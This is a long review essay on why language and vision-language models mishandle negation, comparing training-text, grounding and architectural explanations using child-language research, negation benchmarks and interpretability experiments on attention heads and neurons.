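In a stronger version of the view, the important factor is whether a negation comes with a contrast (the positive statement it could be compared with) and a consequence (something that turns out differently because of the "not"), rather than how often negation appears.

Ordinary text seldom gives both the affirmative and the negated version of a situation. A writer says either that the door was locked or that it wasn't, and the reader never sees how the same story would have gone otherwise. Rezaei and Blanco therefore had to make their own contrasts. They took pairs of neighbouring sentences from Wikipedia, such as "The computer screen stayed blank" and "It didn't display any images", and reversed the second to get "It displayed some images", which no longer follows sensibly from the first. Further training on material of this kind improved BERT and RoBERTa,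 which gives some support to the hypothesis that the training text is the cause.

Rezaei and Blanco had first tried to get Llama 2 and GPT-4 to reverse the Wikipedia sentences, but the models kept changing other words too, so the meaning stayed the same. The two researchers suspect this happened because Wikipedia sentences usually state facts and developers train such models to be truthful.

Parents' speech seems to be richer in contrasts. Liu and Jasbi (2021), in *English Negative Constructions and Communicative Functions in Child Language*, used a program to sort parents' negative sentences from a large database of recorded conversations with children up to the age of six:

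| Function | Example | Parents' sentences | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling | "That's not a farmer" | 28,294 | 42% |
| Knowledge and belief | "I don't think so" | 17,770 | 27% |
| Rejection | "Sarah doesn't like that either" | 10,041 | 15% |
| Possession | "I don't have it" | 5,856 | 9% |
| Inability | "I can't see" | 3,132 | 5% |
| Nonexistence | "There's no more water" | 1,205 | 2% |
| Prohibition | "Don't blame Charlotte" | 671 | 1% |

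Labelling is the largest group, and a contrast is easiest to find there. A child who hears "That's not a farmer" can often see the person or toy, and may have just called it a farmer. Sentences about knowledge and belief are less helpful because a child can't see a parent's thoughts.

The 1% figure for prohibition is misleading because Liu and Jasbi left out every "no" that stood alone. Cameron-Faulkner and colleagues included these and found that prohibition made up 33% of the mother's negative utterances in the earlier recordings and 26% in the later ones. Prohibitions have obvious consequences because the child either stops or gets into trouble.

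| Function in the mother's speech | Brian at 2 years 1 month | Brian at 2 years 8 months |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibition | 33% | 26% |
| Failure ("It wouldn't fit in the box") | 13% | 15% |
| Rejection | 7% | 8% |
| Inability | 6% | 12% |

The table leaves out denial, which came just behind prohibition.

Brian's speech followed his mother's in some respects. "Don't" and "can't" were her most frequent negative contractions, and they were the first two he used. He used "can't" mainly for things he was unable to do, as she did. But he also went through a stage of saying things like "No reach", although his mother hardly ever combined "no" with other words. What he heard most often seems to have influenced which negative word he chose for each purpose. It is less clear that it determined when he understood negation, and this is evidence from only one child.

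### What text can teach about "anymore" and "ever"

Words such as "anymore" and "ever" show how much a model can learn about negation from patterns of words. These words, which linguists call negative polarity items, usually need a negation nearby, although some also appear in questions or after words like "hardly". For example, "She does not drink milk anymore" is good English, but "She drinks milk anymore" is not, at least in most dialects.

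In *BLiMPPI*, Güven, Rogers and colleagues (2026) collected 12,866 pairs of this kind in 33 languages, mostly by taking natural sentences and removing or replacing whatever made the polarity item acceptable. A model passes if it gives the good sentence a higher probability than the bad one. The researchers read these probabilities directly from the models, without having them reason first. They tested 12 multilingual models, including versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 3 and Qwen3, as well as Goldfish, a set of small models each trained on a single language.

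They also tested a very simple program that predicts each word from the four before it, using counts of how often such sequences occur. It has no means of representing what a sentence means. Of all the factors that the researchers examined, the best predictor of whether a model would get a pair right was whether this program did:

| Model | Pairs the simple program solved | Pairs it did not solve | Difference, in points |
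|---|---|---|---|
| Goldfish, 100 MB of text | 93.5% | 73.6% | 19.9 |
| Goldfish, 1 GB of text | 98.5% | 87.8% | 10.7 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 92.5% | 79.4% | 13.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 98.9% | 96.1% | 2.8 |
| Average of the 12 multilingual models | 94.5% | 87.7% | 6.8 |

This fits the idea that models rely on local word patterns where they can, but it doesn't prove it, because the pairs the program got wrong may be harder for any learner. The program did worse when more words separated the negation from the polarity item, and so did every language model.

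The last column is more of a problem for the training-text view. Gemma 3 27B got 96.1% of the pairs right even where short word sequences didn't reveal the answer, so it had learned much more from text than those sequences. On English, the multilingual models averaged 98.5%, compared with 62.3% for the simple program, although there were only 212 English pairs.

This doesn't take an enormous amount of text, either. Güven and colleagues tested seven models, each trained on about 20 million words in one language, which is close to what a talkative family says to a child in three years. The models went over the text ten times, and all of them scored far above chance. Research that Güven and colleagues cite found that children of 11 or 12 still don't understand polarity items as adults do, but it tested comprehension, while the models only had to prefer a grammatical sentence.

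This difference limits what BLiMPPI can show about "not". A model can learn that "anymore" belongs with "not" without learning that "She does not drink milk" is false if she drinks milk. Models evidently learn the grammar of negation well from text, so if the text falls short, it does so in conveying what negation means.

### Children learn from much less

The obvious objection is that children learn negation from far less language. If a million negations are enough for a toddler, but 50 million were not enough for RoBERTa, the problem would seem to be the learner rather than the text.

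Defenders of the view reply that the million a child hears are of a different kind. When Brian couldn't get hold of a white object, his mother asked whether he would like the red one instead, and then asked, "Can you not reach it?" He had just tried to reach it, so he knew what the sentence was about before she said it. A transcript of her words leaves out most of what made them easy to understand.

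The reply is reasonable, but it leaves open whether better text would be enough. If models mainly lack contrasts, people can write them, as Rezaei and Blanco did, but text can't fully replace seeing the object out of reach if models need that. Results from BabyBERTa, a small model trained on transcripts of speech to children, suggest that text alone may provide part of the benefit, because training the model on one kind of negation usually helped with the others too.

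The training-text view also has to explain why models are much better at picking a correct negation from a list than at dropping an answer that a negation rules out. A shortage of contrasts in the training text could explain why supplying them in the prompt helps so much. It doesn't explain what happens inside the model when the contrasts are missing, or why the model so often keeps its original answer.

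## The case that models lack a world and speakers to learn from

On the grounding view, models handle negation badly because they lack the scenes and speakers that give it meaning. Children hear "no" from people who are stopping, refusing or correcting them. A toddler who reaches for a hot pan and hears "No!" can see the pan, feel a hand on their arm and tell that the parent wants them to stop. A model that learns from text gets only "no" and the words around it.

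This view applies an old puzzle, the symbol grounding problem, to negation. A dictionary explains words with other words, so someone who knew none of them could look up definitions forever without learning what any word means. Roboticists usually try to solve this by linking words to what a machine sees or touches, but this works better for "ball" than for "not".

Supporters of the view therefore use feelings and intentions to explain how children learn "no". Förster and colleagues describe two ways a child might link the word to a feeling. Spitz proposed that a child who is stopped from doing something gets frustrated, connects the frustration with the parent's "no", and later uses the word to refuse. Parents also put a child's apparent feelings into words, as in "No, you don't like that" when the child turns away from food.

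### Guessing "no" from silent videos

Gomes and colleagues tested how much a scene reveals about a negative word. They showed adults muted 40-second clips of parents with small children and asked what the parent had said when a beep sounded. The adults already understood negation, so if they failed, the clips must have lacked the information they needed.

In one experiment, 540 adults watched footage from a head camera worn by a child called Asa between the ages of 7 and 23 months, and had to guess a single word. Some saw only the video, while others also read captions that left out only that word.

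McDermott-Hinman and Feiman report that viewers who saw only the video correctly guessed "no" over half the time when the parent was forbidding something, but only 10% of the time when the parent was denying a statement. These viewers never correctly guessed "not". With full captions, over half of the guesses for denials were right, whether the missing word was "no" or "not".

"No" used to forbid something was easier to guess from video than any other kind of word in the experiment, including common nouns. Captions didn't make it easier to guess. The researchers noticed that these scenes often looked urgent. In one, Asa reached for his father's phone and his father quickly took it away.

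The zero for "not" is partly due to strict scoring, which required the exact word. When the missing word was "no" or "not", viewers guessed "no" 472 times and "not" only 195 times across all the conditions. Some viewers may have realised that the parent was using a negation and still scored nothing.

The other experiment avoided this problem by accepting any of "no", "not" and "n't". It used recordings of four other families. Viewers who saw only the video still rarely guessed a negation when the parent was denying something. Other participants read the parent's sentence with a gap where the negation had been, with or without the video. As a check, they also read positive sentences with a gap where "not" would have fitted, such as "The doggie is ___ yellow!"

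| What participants had | Added a negation to a denial | Added a negation to a similar positive sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence only | 69% | 11% |
| Sentence and video | 86% | 7% |

A single written sentence was therefore enough for most participants to recognise a denial, and they weren't just putting "not" wherever it would fit.

### What the scene teaches

These results suggest that a scene can teach a child what "no" means as a prohibition, but that children learn truth-functional negation mainly from the surrounding language. The speech in Asa's recordings is consistent with this. Of the 205 instances of "no" whose use the researchers' coders agreed on, 176 were prohibitions, and of the 45 such instances of "not", 42 were denials. Viewers could guess "no" from the scene, and it was also the word Asa mostly heard when someone was stopping him.

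This weakens the view that models fail at negation because they lack grounding. Models fail at truth-functional negation, and adults relied on the surrounding words for that kind. A text model has far more of this linguistic context than any child. The scenes it lacks are most informative about a different kind of negation, prohibition.

Supporters can reply that the adults who read only a sentence still had a lifetime of experience. Knowing that parents are more likely to stop a toddler eating rocks than vegetables, for example, may have helped them fill the gaps. They were also placing a word they already knew, whereas a child has to work out what an unfamiliar word means. The experiments therefore don't show that someone could learn negation from text alone.

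Adding the video also helped somewhat with denials, raising the figure from 69% to 86%. Some events, such as a batter swinging at a ball and missing, seem to suggest a negative description by themselves. In further experiments by Gomes, adults and children aged four to seven used more negation to describe failed actions than successful ones, whether or not they had seen a successful version first.

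A shared scene could help a toddler learn "not" by prompting a negated thought. In a 1975 study, two-year-olds who saw several identical objects and one different one were more likely to describe the odd one out with a negation, for example by calling a ball among ducks "not a duck". If a child is already thinking this when an adult says "The ball is not a duck", the child only has to match the words to parts of the thought. This is a better argument for grounding than the one from prohibition, but it assumes that the child can already think negated thoughts.

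Some evidence also comes from a child who had almost no language to learn from. Deaf children without access to a sign language often invent their own gesture system, called homesign. Gomes and colleagues discuss one such child, who used negation first for refusal and later for denial. If scenes and people were enough for this child, they may matter more than the video experiments suggest. But the child's negation was a headshake, which he could have copied from the adults around him, and he may have had the concept of negation all along.

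Children might also learn negation through prohibition, first linking "no" to being stopped and then building the general concept from that link. If so, their early experience with "no" might be expected to help them understand it before "not". Yet in the search experiments, toddlers came to understand both words at the same age. This counts against the idea but doesn't rule it out, since prohibition might help a child form a concept that the child then connects to both words.

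### Teaching a robot to say "no"

Förster and colleagues tried to build the process that Spitz described. They used iCub, a humanoid robot that looks like a child, and asked people to teach it the names of shapes printed on boxes. The teachers didn't know the researchers were interested in negation. They had to imagine that the robot was a child who couldn't yet speak and who liked some boxes and disliked others.

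The researchers had given each shape a value of 1, 0 or −1. The robot smiled and reached for a box with a positive value, and frowned and turned its head away from one with a negative value. These values changed between sessions, so the teachers couldn't know in advance what the robot would refuse.

In each of the two experiments, every teacher had five sessions of about five minutes. In the rejection experiment, the teachers responded to the robot's likes and dislikes. In the prohibition experiment, they also had to push the robot's arm back during the first three sessions to stop it touching two or three forbidden boxes. The push made the robot frown. The last two sessions were the same as in the rejection experiment, so that the researchers could compare what the robots had learned.

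The robot started with no words. After each session, software picked out the most strongly stressed word in each of the teacher's utterances and stored it with a record of what the robot had been sensing and doing at the time, including whether its state was positive or negative. In later sessions, when the teacher held up a box, the software looked for the stored record closest to the robot's current state, and the robot spoke the matching word. If a teacher had often stressed "no" while the robot was frowning, the robot could come to say "no" when it frowned again.

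The teachers stressed negation words both in prohibitions and when describing what the robot seemed not to want. The words were therefore easy for the software to pick out and could become linked to the robot's negative state. Förster and colleagues conclude that feelings or wishes play a pivotal part in how children acquire their first negation words, and that adults contribute through how they respond to those feelings or wishes.

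The researchers also found a problem with learning from prohibition. The software links a word to whatever is happening while the teacher speaks, but the parts of a prohibition don't always happen at the same time. For example, a teacher might say "no" while the robot is still smiling and reaching for a forbidden box, before the push makes it frown. The robot would then connect "no" with wanting something. The researchers say this raises serious questions about learning by simple association.

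Even when such a robot uses "no" appropriately, it is only saying a word that fits its current state. It can't combine "no" with "in the bucket" and work out that the ball must be somewhere else. The robot's "feelings" were also just numbers the researchers assigned. The experiments show how a learner could pick up a "no" of refusal from people, but not how it would then learn truth-functional negation.

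### Adding pictures

If seeing the world were enough to learn negation, models trained on pictures as well as text should handle it better. OpenAI's CLIP, a widely used model of this kind from 2021, turns a picture and a caption into two lists of numbers without writing out any reasoning. Training makes the lists more similar when the picture and caption belong together.

Alhamoud and colleagues tested CLIP and related models on searching for pictures and choosing between descriptions. In the search task, adding a negation to the query reduced how often the right photograph appeared in the top five results, by about 7 to 8 percentage points for three versions of CLIP. The drop reached 23 points for another model when the collection included pairs of computer-generated pictures that differed mainly in whether one object was present.

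In the other task, the model had to choose the correct description of a picture from four. The best score on ordinary photographs was 39%, compared with 25% for guessing. Larger models did no better. Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar (2026), in *Negation Through Affirmation*, separate CLIP's results by what the correct description mentions, for two collections of photographs:

| Correct description | COCO photographs | VOC2007 photographs |
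|---|---|---|
| Mentions only what is present | 69.1% | 82.6% |
| Mentions something present and something absent | 39.3% | 59.0% |
| Mentions only what is absent | 6.8% | 3.3% |

The scores in the last row are far below chance because CLIP tends to choose whichever description mentions something in the picture. In one example, the correct description says there is no car, but CLIP chooses "No tennis racket is present in this image" for a picture that contains a tennis racket.

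The benchmark *NegVQA* tests models that answer questions about pictures, which are closer to ordinary chatbots. GPT-4o negated existing questions to produce new ones, such as "What is not parked in front of the garage?", each with two possible answers. The models had to reply with a letter straight away. The best of the 20 models, Qwen2-VL-72B, got 92.2% of the original questions right but only 72.7% of the 7,379 negated ones. On average, the models lost 29.7 points.

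The researchers answered 100 of the negated questions themselves and got 89% right. They attributed their mistakes to missing specialist knowledge and errors in the questions, rather than to the negations.

Newer models have improved, but the problem remains. Cai, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Skeleton-and-Strategy Prompting*, tested several on the same benchmark, where guessing would score 50%. They gave each model either the question alone or the question with its general form (such as "Which X is not Y?") and a one-sentence strategy for answering such questions. The model wrote the strategy itself after seeing examples.

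| Model | Plain question | With form and strategy |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision2 8B | 73.2% | 76.3% |
| Qwen3-VL 8B | 70.6% | 75.5% |
| InternVL3 8B | 65.1% | 79.1% |
| InternVL3 2B | 61.2% | 67.8% |
| Qwen3-VL 2B | 51.0% | 54.4% |

An 8-billion-parameter model now slightly outscores the 72-billion-parameter model that did best in 2025. Because a written strategy adds no information about the picture, the improvement it brings also suggests that some mistakes come from misreading the question rather than the picture.

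Hints can also lower a model's score. When Cai and colleagues told the models to remove the negation, answer the positive question and then choose the other option, Qwen3-VL 2B fell from 51.0% to 29.8%. That is far below chance, which suggests that the model often answered the positive question without then switching to the other option.

The only commercial model in their study was GPT-4o, which is now old. But in tests by Yoon and colleagues, the more recent GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 also had trouble with negated questions about pictures.

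### Captions rarely mention what is absent

Pictures may help so little because the text paired with them rarely mentions what is absent. Hardly anyone captioning a photograph of a dog on a sofa would mention that it contains no cat. Reporting bias is probably even stronger in captions than in ordinary text. *NegVQA* reports that the word "not" appears in only 1.1% of the conversations used to fine-tune LLaVA, a typical model that answers questions about pictures.

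CLIP's training also does little to teach the model negation, even when captions contain it. The model learns to pick out a picture's caption from among the captions of other pictures. Sammani, Chamiti and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Negation Is a Geometry Problem in Vision-Language Models* that it hardly ever has to choose between "a dog on the grass" and "a dog not on the grass". It can usually find the right caption by matching the nouns to the picture.

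To test whether captions were the problem, Alhamoud and colleagues trained CLIP further on about ten million pictures. With the original captions, its score on the COCO multiple-choice questions fell from 39.2% to 34.7%. With captions that also mentioned absent objects, it rose to 47.3%. The pictures came from the same collection, so the captions must account for most of the difference. Adding practice on multiple-choice questions raised the score to 54.4%, but some of that gain may come from familiarity with the format.

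CLIP also seems to have much of the visual information it needs. Pokhrel and colleagues wrote a procedure that separates the objects a caption describes as present from those it describes as absent. It then lowers the caption's score if a supposedly absent object seems to be in the picture. This raised one version of CLIP from 24.8% to 82.4% on the COCO questions, with no further training of CLIP itself. The model could evidently detect the objects but had no good way to apply the negation. However, the researchers supplied the rule for negation, and the procedure got its best results by also using information from the other answer options.

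CLIP also encodes some information about negation. Sammani and colleagues took 4,000 captions, had a language model negate them, and trained a simple classifier on the numbers inside CLIP's text component. The classifier distinguished the negated captions from the originals at least 99% of the time. It may only have been detecting words such as "not", so this doesn't show that CLIP represents what they mean. But when the researchers shifted CLIP's internal numbers in the direction the classifier had found, the share of searches with a suitable top result rose from 44.9% to 54.3%, as judged by another AI model.

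The search scores in these studies may make CLIP look worse than it is. Many photographs fit a description such as "a clean, empty kitchen with no person in sight", but the benchmark by Alhamoud and colleagues counts only one as correct. By that standard, 24% of CLIP's top results were correct. When Sammani and colleagues had an AI model judge whether the picture fitted the description, 40% were. The multiple-choice results don't have this problem and still show a severe weakness.

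The language of the caption also matters. *Disparities In Negation Understanding Across Languages In Vision-Language Models* (Moraitaki, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested a method for correcting negation errors in seven languages. Its effectiveness varied by language, with substantial improvements particularly in English, Greek, Spanish and Tagalog. A correction that works for English "not" may not suit a language that forms its negatives differently.

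### Pictures without interaction

Supporters of the grounding view can object that none of this is a fair test. CLIP is trained on still photographs with captions by strangers, who aren't talking to it and don't want anything from it. It never reaches for something and gets stopped, or calls a cat a dog and is told "No, that's not a dog". Its training therefore includes the scene in Spitz's proposal, but not the frustration or the speaker.

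The objection is reasonable, so poor results from CLIP can't refute the view. They show only that training on pictures with ordinary captions is not enough. Video of children's daily lives comes closer to what children experience, but a model trained on it, like the one in *DevBench*, still can't interact with the people and objects in the video.

On the other hand, the adults in the silent-video experiments were also only watching, and they could still recognise prohibitions. But they had years of experience with being told "no", so a learner may still have to take part in such exchanges before it can understand them by watching.

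A better test would train two copies of a model on the same language, but let one of them also act while people stop and correct it. Both copies would then have to follow instructions such as "Don't touch the red one" and find a ball after hearing "It's not in the bucket". The results from Gomes and colleagues suggest that interaction would help more with following the instructions than with finding the ball. If the interactive copy were much better at finding the ball, that would be strong evidence that models need a world and speakers to learn what "not" means.

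## The case that the network and its training objective are the cause

Models might also handle negation badly because of how they work and what their training rewards. A network that answers questions by adding up associations will answer "Madrid" once it has processed "capital" and "Spain", because "not" has no associations that point to a better answer. Researchers can test this explanation more directly than the previous two, because they can switch off parts of a trained model and see whether its answer changes.

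### Why adding up associations is not enough

*Summing Up the Facts* (Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda, 2024) studied how language models recall facts about a subject. On a small set of facts, it found several separate mechanisms, none sufficient alone, whose contributions add up to the right answer. In the prompt "The Colosseum is in the country of", for example, "Colosseum" and "country" each contribute independently to "Italy".

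"Not" can't work this way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each phrase adds a fixed number of points to each possible answer, whatever the rest of the question contains:

| | Madrid | Paris |
|---|---|---|
| "capital of" | 2 | 2 |
| "Spain" | 3 | 0 |
| "France" | 0 | 3 |

For Spain, Madrid outscores Paris 5 to 2, so to reverse the order, "not" would have to raise Paris's score by over 3 points more than Madrid's. For France the scores are swapped, so "not" would have to do the opposite. No fixed contribution can do both. If "not" always adds 4 points to Paris, the model will be right about Spain and most other countries but wrong about France. To do better, the network has to respond to the combination of "not" and "Spain".

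Hermann, Grefenstette and Blunsom (2013), in *"Not not bad" is not "bad"*, made a formal version of this argument about an older kind of language model. They divide a word's meaning into a domain, such as colour, and a value, such as blue. "Blue" and "not blue" share a domain, so negation should change only the value. "Not" therefore has no value of its own and acts only as a function on other words.

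The models they discuss give each word a vector **v** for its content and a matrix M for the way it changes other words. In the simplified version that they analyse, the matrix of a phrase is the sum of its words' matrices. Negating a word *a* should change its content but not the way it combines with other words, which leads to a contradiction:

M(not) + M(*a*) = M(*a*), so M(not) = 0

M(not) × **v**(*a*) = **v**(*a*) with its value flipped, so M(not) ≠ 0

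The proof doesn't apply to transformers, because Hermann and colleagues left out the nonlinear steps that neural networks normally include. They doubted that a simple nonlinear step would fix the models they studied, but they also cited a network that learned propositional logic using such steps.

Transformers have plenty of them. Between the attention layers are feed-forward layers, made up of simple units called neurons, and a neuron can respond to a combination. Let *n* be 1 if the prompt contains "not" and 0 otherwise, and let *a* be 1 if it contains "amphibian" and 0 otherwise. A neuron that computes

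max(0, *n* + *a* − 1)

outputs 1 only when both words are present, and the network can use that output to lower the score of "frog". So transformers can in principle do what simple addition can't. Whether training leads them to do it reliably is a separate question.

### When training puts opposites close together

Search systems are the clearest example of a training objective that makes negation harder to handle. Many turn the query and each document into separate lists of numbers, then return the documents whose numbers are most similar to the query's. Developers often train these systems with a contrastive objective, which moves texts with different content further apart. But a statement and its negation have nearly the same content, as Petcu and colleagues point out, so the system may place them close together even though they convey opposite information.

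One of their test queries asks which wavelengths of light chlorophyll does *not* absorb. One document explains that plants reflect green light, and the other explains that chlorophyll absorbs blue and red. Both are about chlorophyll and light, so a system that mainly measures topic similarity has little basis for preferring the first.

Petcu and colleagues tested 20 models on pairs of queries like this. Models that encode the query and the document separately generally did poorly on every type of negation. Most models that process the two together did well. So did language models used to rank documents, except the smallest, a version of Qwen2 with 1.5 billion parameters.

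The exceptions make it hard to attribute the failures to the objective alone. Sentence-T5 encodes texts separately and its developers trained it to recognise similar sentences, yet it handled negation well. Its training data may have helped, because they came from inference tests, which include contradictions. But a version of DeBERTa also trained on inference data did poorly, even though it reads both texts together. BM25, an old method that matches words and involves no neural training, also did poorly. The 20 models differ in design, objective and data, so the comparison can't separate these causes.

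Further training on negation harmed general search in one design but not in another. Petcu and colleagues trained a model that encodes each text separately on NevIR, an existing set of negated queries. Its accuracy rose from 12% after the first pass through the data to 52% after the twentieth, while its score on a general search test fell from 0.35 to 0.06, where a perfect system would score 1. Mistral-7B, a language model, improved from 70% to 78% on the negated queries, and its general search score rose slightly. This suggests that a system that compares separately encoded texts has trouble handling both topic and negation, while a language model that processes the texts together doesn't face the same trade-off.

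The argument from similarity explains failures on negation quite well in search systems and in CLIP, which learns to match pictures and captions in a comparable way. It doesn't explain why a chatbot answers "Madrid", because chatbots learn by predicting the next token, which doesn't directly reward them for treating similar texts alike.

### Attention heads that bring back the wrong answer

Zhou and colleagues looked for the cause inside six base language models, which had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. Each model had about 7 billion parameters. The test had 162 questions, each phrased four ways, for a total of 648 pairs of prompts. Each pair had a negated prompt and a positive one in which "indeed" replaced the negation, as in "An animal that is indeed an amphibian is a".

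The models' high sensitivity suggested that they were processing "not" somewhere, so the researchers looked for what was cancelling its effect. Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running total, and the model predicts the next token from the total at the last position in the prompt. Researchers can therefore estimate what each layer contributed, or disable a layer's attention and see what the model predicts without it.

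An attention head divides its attention among the tokens it can draw information from. Zhou and colleagues disabled heads at the last position by forcing them to attend only to the current token and the first token, a meaningless marker, so they could no longer bring in information from elsewhere in the prompt. This method makes use of the fact that many heads tend to attend to the first token when they have no particular function to perform. The researchers applied it to every layer from a chosen starting layer to the last, and tried different starting layers.

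| Model | Positive accuracy | Negative accuracy | Sensitivity | Negative accuracy with late attention disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 95.2% | 50.5% | 97.4% | 67.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | 93.5% | 57.6% | 96.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3 | 91.8% | 55.7% | 95.2% | 64.2% |
| Gemma 2 | 96.5% | 49.7% | 97.5% | 66.1% |
| Mistral v0.1 | 96.3% | 45.2% | 95.1% | 65.9% |
| OLMo 2 | 96.3% | 54.0% | 97.8% | 68.7% |

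All six models handled negation better when Zhou and colleagues disabled attention from a certain layer onward. The best layer to start from was always in the second half of the network, and disabling attention from there did little harm to accuracy on positive prompts. Zhou and colleagues conclude that some of the later attention heads are shortcut heads, which promote associated words, such as "frog" for "amphibian", whether or not the prompt contains "not".

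The last column somewhat overstates the improvement, because the researchers chose the best starting layer for each model using the same prompts. The gain also ranges from about 8 percentage points for Qwen2.5 to 21 for Mistral. Since the models still got about a third of the negated prompts wrong, shortcut heads can only be part of the problem.

Researchers disabled attention in Llama 3.1 a few layers at a time. Accuracy on negated prompts dropped sharply when they disabled layers around layer 14, so those layers help with negation. Accuracy rose when they disabled layers around layer 17, and changed little when they disabled much later layers.

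The models had no instruction training, so it can't have produced these heads. Zhou and colleagues also tested versions of OLMo 2 saved during pretraining. Negative accuracy fell sharply near the beginning, then recovered and levelled off. The researchers suggest that the shortcut heads form during this early stage. A model may learn that frogs go with amphibians before it learns how "not" should change the answer. But the researchers inferred this timing from the scores and didn't trace the heads themselves through training.

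### Suppressing "frog" or building "not an amphibian"

Zhou and colleagues also asked how a model gets the right answer when it does. They consider two possibilities:

- **Suppression:** the model raises the scores of animals in general, then lowers those of amphibians.
- **Construction:** the model builds an internal representation of "not an amphibian", which itself raises the scores of suitable animals, such as mammals.

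Information about "not" reaches the negated word very early in Llama 3.1 and Mistral. By layer 4, a simple classifier could almost always detect whether the prompt was negated from the activations at "amphibian", the negated word. Disabling attention showed that layers around 14 matter for passing this information to the end of the prompt.

The researchers used the logit lens to find out what those layers contribute. This method applies the model's final step, which turns internal numbers into scores for words, to the output of a single layer. The middle layers raised the score of "solid" for "not a gas", "America" for "not in Asia", and "inland" for "not located near the ocean".

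Another language model then checked the ten words that each of the middle layers raised most. It found at least one word related to the negated phrase, such as "solid" for "not a gas", in over 80% of the prompts. The words the layers lowered most included ones related to the original concept in over 30%. The researchers conclude that models use both methods but rely more on construction.

The test behind the 80% figure was lenient, because the checker considered about 90 words for each prompt and needed only one match. But matches were most common at layer 14, where disabling attention did the most damage, and there is no obvious reason for chance matches to peak there.

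"Solid" is a contrary of "gas", not its negation, because something that isn't a gas may be a liquid. A model that turns "not a gas" into "solid" can name something that isn't a gas, which is all these prompts require, but this doesn't show that it can use "not" to reverse the truth value of a statement. The method should also work less well for phrases with no obvious opposite, such as "the capital of Spain".

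### Following "What is not the capital of Spain?"

Yoon and colleagues studied questions of this kind in four instruction-tuned models, but most of their results are for Gemma 3 12B. To learn how a model succeeds, they first selected cases where it had replaced its original answer with a suitable alternative.

Their main method was activation patching. The researchers run a model on the ordinary question and on the negated one, then copy some of the internal numbers from one run into the other. If this moves the model's preference between "Madrid" and "Paris" all the way to what it was in the other run, the effect is 100%. If nothing changes, it is 0%. By copying only what attention carries between particular words, they could trace the route that "not" takes through the question:

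| Route | Layers where the effect was largest | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| From "not" to "the capital of" | 8–11 | 15.1% |
| From "the capital of" to the last position | 22–25 | 21.9% |
| From "Spain" to the last position | 28–31 | 15.6% |
| From "not" straight to the last position | – | 1.3% |

The percentages are averages over many questions, and "Spain" stands for whatever words identify the original answer. "Not" has little direct influence on the prediction. Its effect seems to go first to the words that specify the kind of answer required, and from there to the end of the prompt.

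At that point, "Paris" doesn't yet seem to be the model's answer. Yoon and colleagues subtracted the internal numbers for each ordinary question from those for its negated version. The differences pointed in much the same direction whatever the question was about. Their average similarity to the mean difference was 0.853, where 1 means identical directions. The researchers call this shared direction the negation signal. It seems to mark the question as negated for later layers, without specifying the new answer.

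When the researchers removed the signal from the last position, Gemma 3 12B went back to its original answer in up to 48.6% of cases. This is strong evidence that the signal matters in that model. The other models are less convincing. In the detailed comparison, which removed the signal at one fixed layer per model, the results were as follows:

| Model | Gave the original answer, signal intact | Gave the original answer, signal removed |
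|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.6% | 41.8% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 13.8% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.1% | 11.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.6% | 19.7% |

The chosen layer wasn't the most effective one for Qwen or Llama. A later experiment used different layers for these two models, but removing the signal still restored the original answer only 11% of the time in Qwen and 21% in Llama, compared with over 50% in both Gemma models. A single shared direction may therefore matter less outside the Gemma family.

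Once the signal arrives, three things change in Gemma 3 12B. Attention heads that would normally use "Spain" to retrieve "Madrid" attend less to "Spain". In one of these heads, the share of attention going to such words falls from 36.3% to 8.6%. Other heads attend more to "the capital of" and favour cities in general. Certain neurons in the feed-forward layers favour a particular city, such as Paris.

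The favoured answer tends to be the same for every question of a given type, whichever answer the model has to avoid. This may explain the models' default answers, and it closely resembles the fixed bonus for Paris in the invented scores.

To test how much these parts matter, Yoon and colleagues reset five heads and 256 neurons to the values they had for the ordinary question. This moved the model's preference 35.2% of the way back towards its original answer, compared with 2.2% for randomly chosen parts. These heads and neurons clearly contribute, but most of the effect must come from elsewhere in the network. The head whose attention to "Spain" falls sharply accounts for very little by itself, since restoring what it took from such words moved the preference by only 0.8%.

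The neurons also do more than promote "Paris". When the researchers doubled the changes that negation causes in them, the original answer became far less probable, but the alternative became somewhat less probable too. Much of the neurons' effect therefore seems to come from suppressing the original answer.

Suppression seems to matter more here than in the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, possibly because the questions differ. A model can represent "not an amphibian" as a class of other animals and promote that class. "Not the capital of Spain" rules out one city without suggesting another, so the model has to suppress "Madrid" and default to another answer that was already likely.

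### A competing mechanism or a weak correction

Zhou and colleagues think the model fails because a separate mechanism overrides the negation after the model has processed it correctly. Yoon and colleagues think the model's way of handling negation is itself inadequate, because it may not suppress "Madrid" enough, or may favour the answer it should avoid.

To test the second explanation, Yoon and colleagues compared successes with failures. The head that reduces its attention to words like "Spain" also did so when the model failed, but by less, from 38.1% to 17.2%. They then took 606 questions on which Gemma 3 12B had repeated its original answer and artificially strengthened the correction by doubling the neurons' changes and removing what five heads were taking from words like "Spain". The model still repeated its original answer on 57.6% of the questions, so a stronger correction would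 prevent many of the failures, but not most.

Nearly all of the improvement came from the neurons. Removing the heads' contribution alone left 94.9% of the failures in place. This counts against the idea that a few heads bring "Madrid" back but doesn't refute it, because Zhou and colleagues disabled all attention from a certain layer onwards, whereas this test removed only what five heads were taking from certain words.

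Yoon and colleagues' own explanation also has a gap. Models repeat confident answers more often, which would make sense if the heads retrieved those answers too strongly for the correction to offset. But the researchers found that the heads' support for the original answer in the ordinary question was no higher in cases that later failed, and in Gemma 3 4B it was lower. If confident answers are harder to override, the extra support must come from another part of the network.

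A related experiment supports parts of both accounts. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer, such as completing "The capital of France is", and told it not to use that word. The model answered each question 16 times. Rana fitted a curve to the results, where *p* is the probability that the model gave the word before the ban:

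chance of using the banned word = 1 / (1 + e^(2.95 − 2.76*p*))

This chance rises from 5% when *p* is 0 to 45% when *p* is 1, so the ban fails more often when the obvious answer is more likely.

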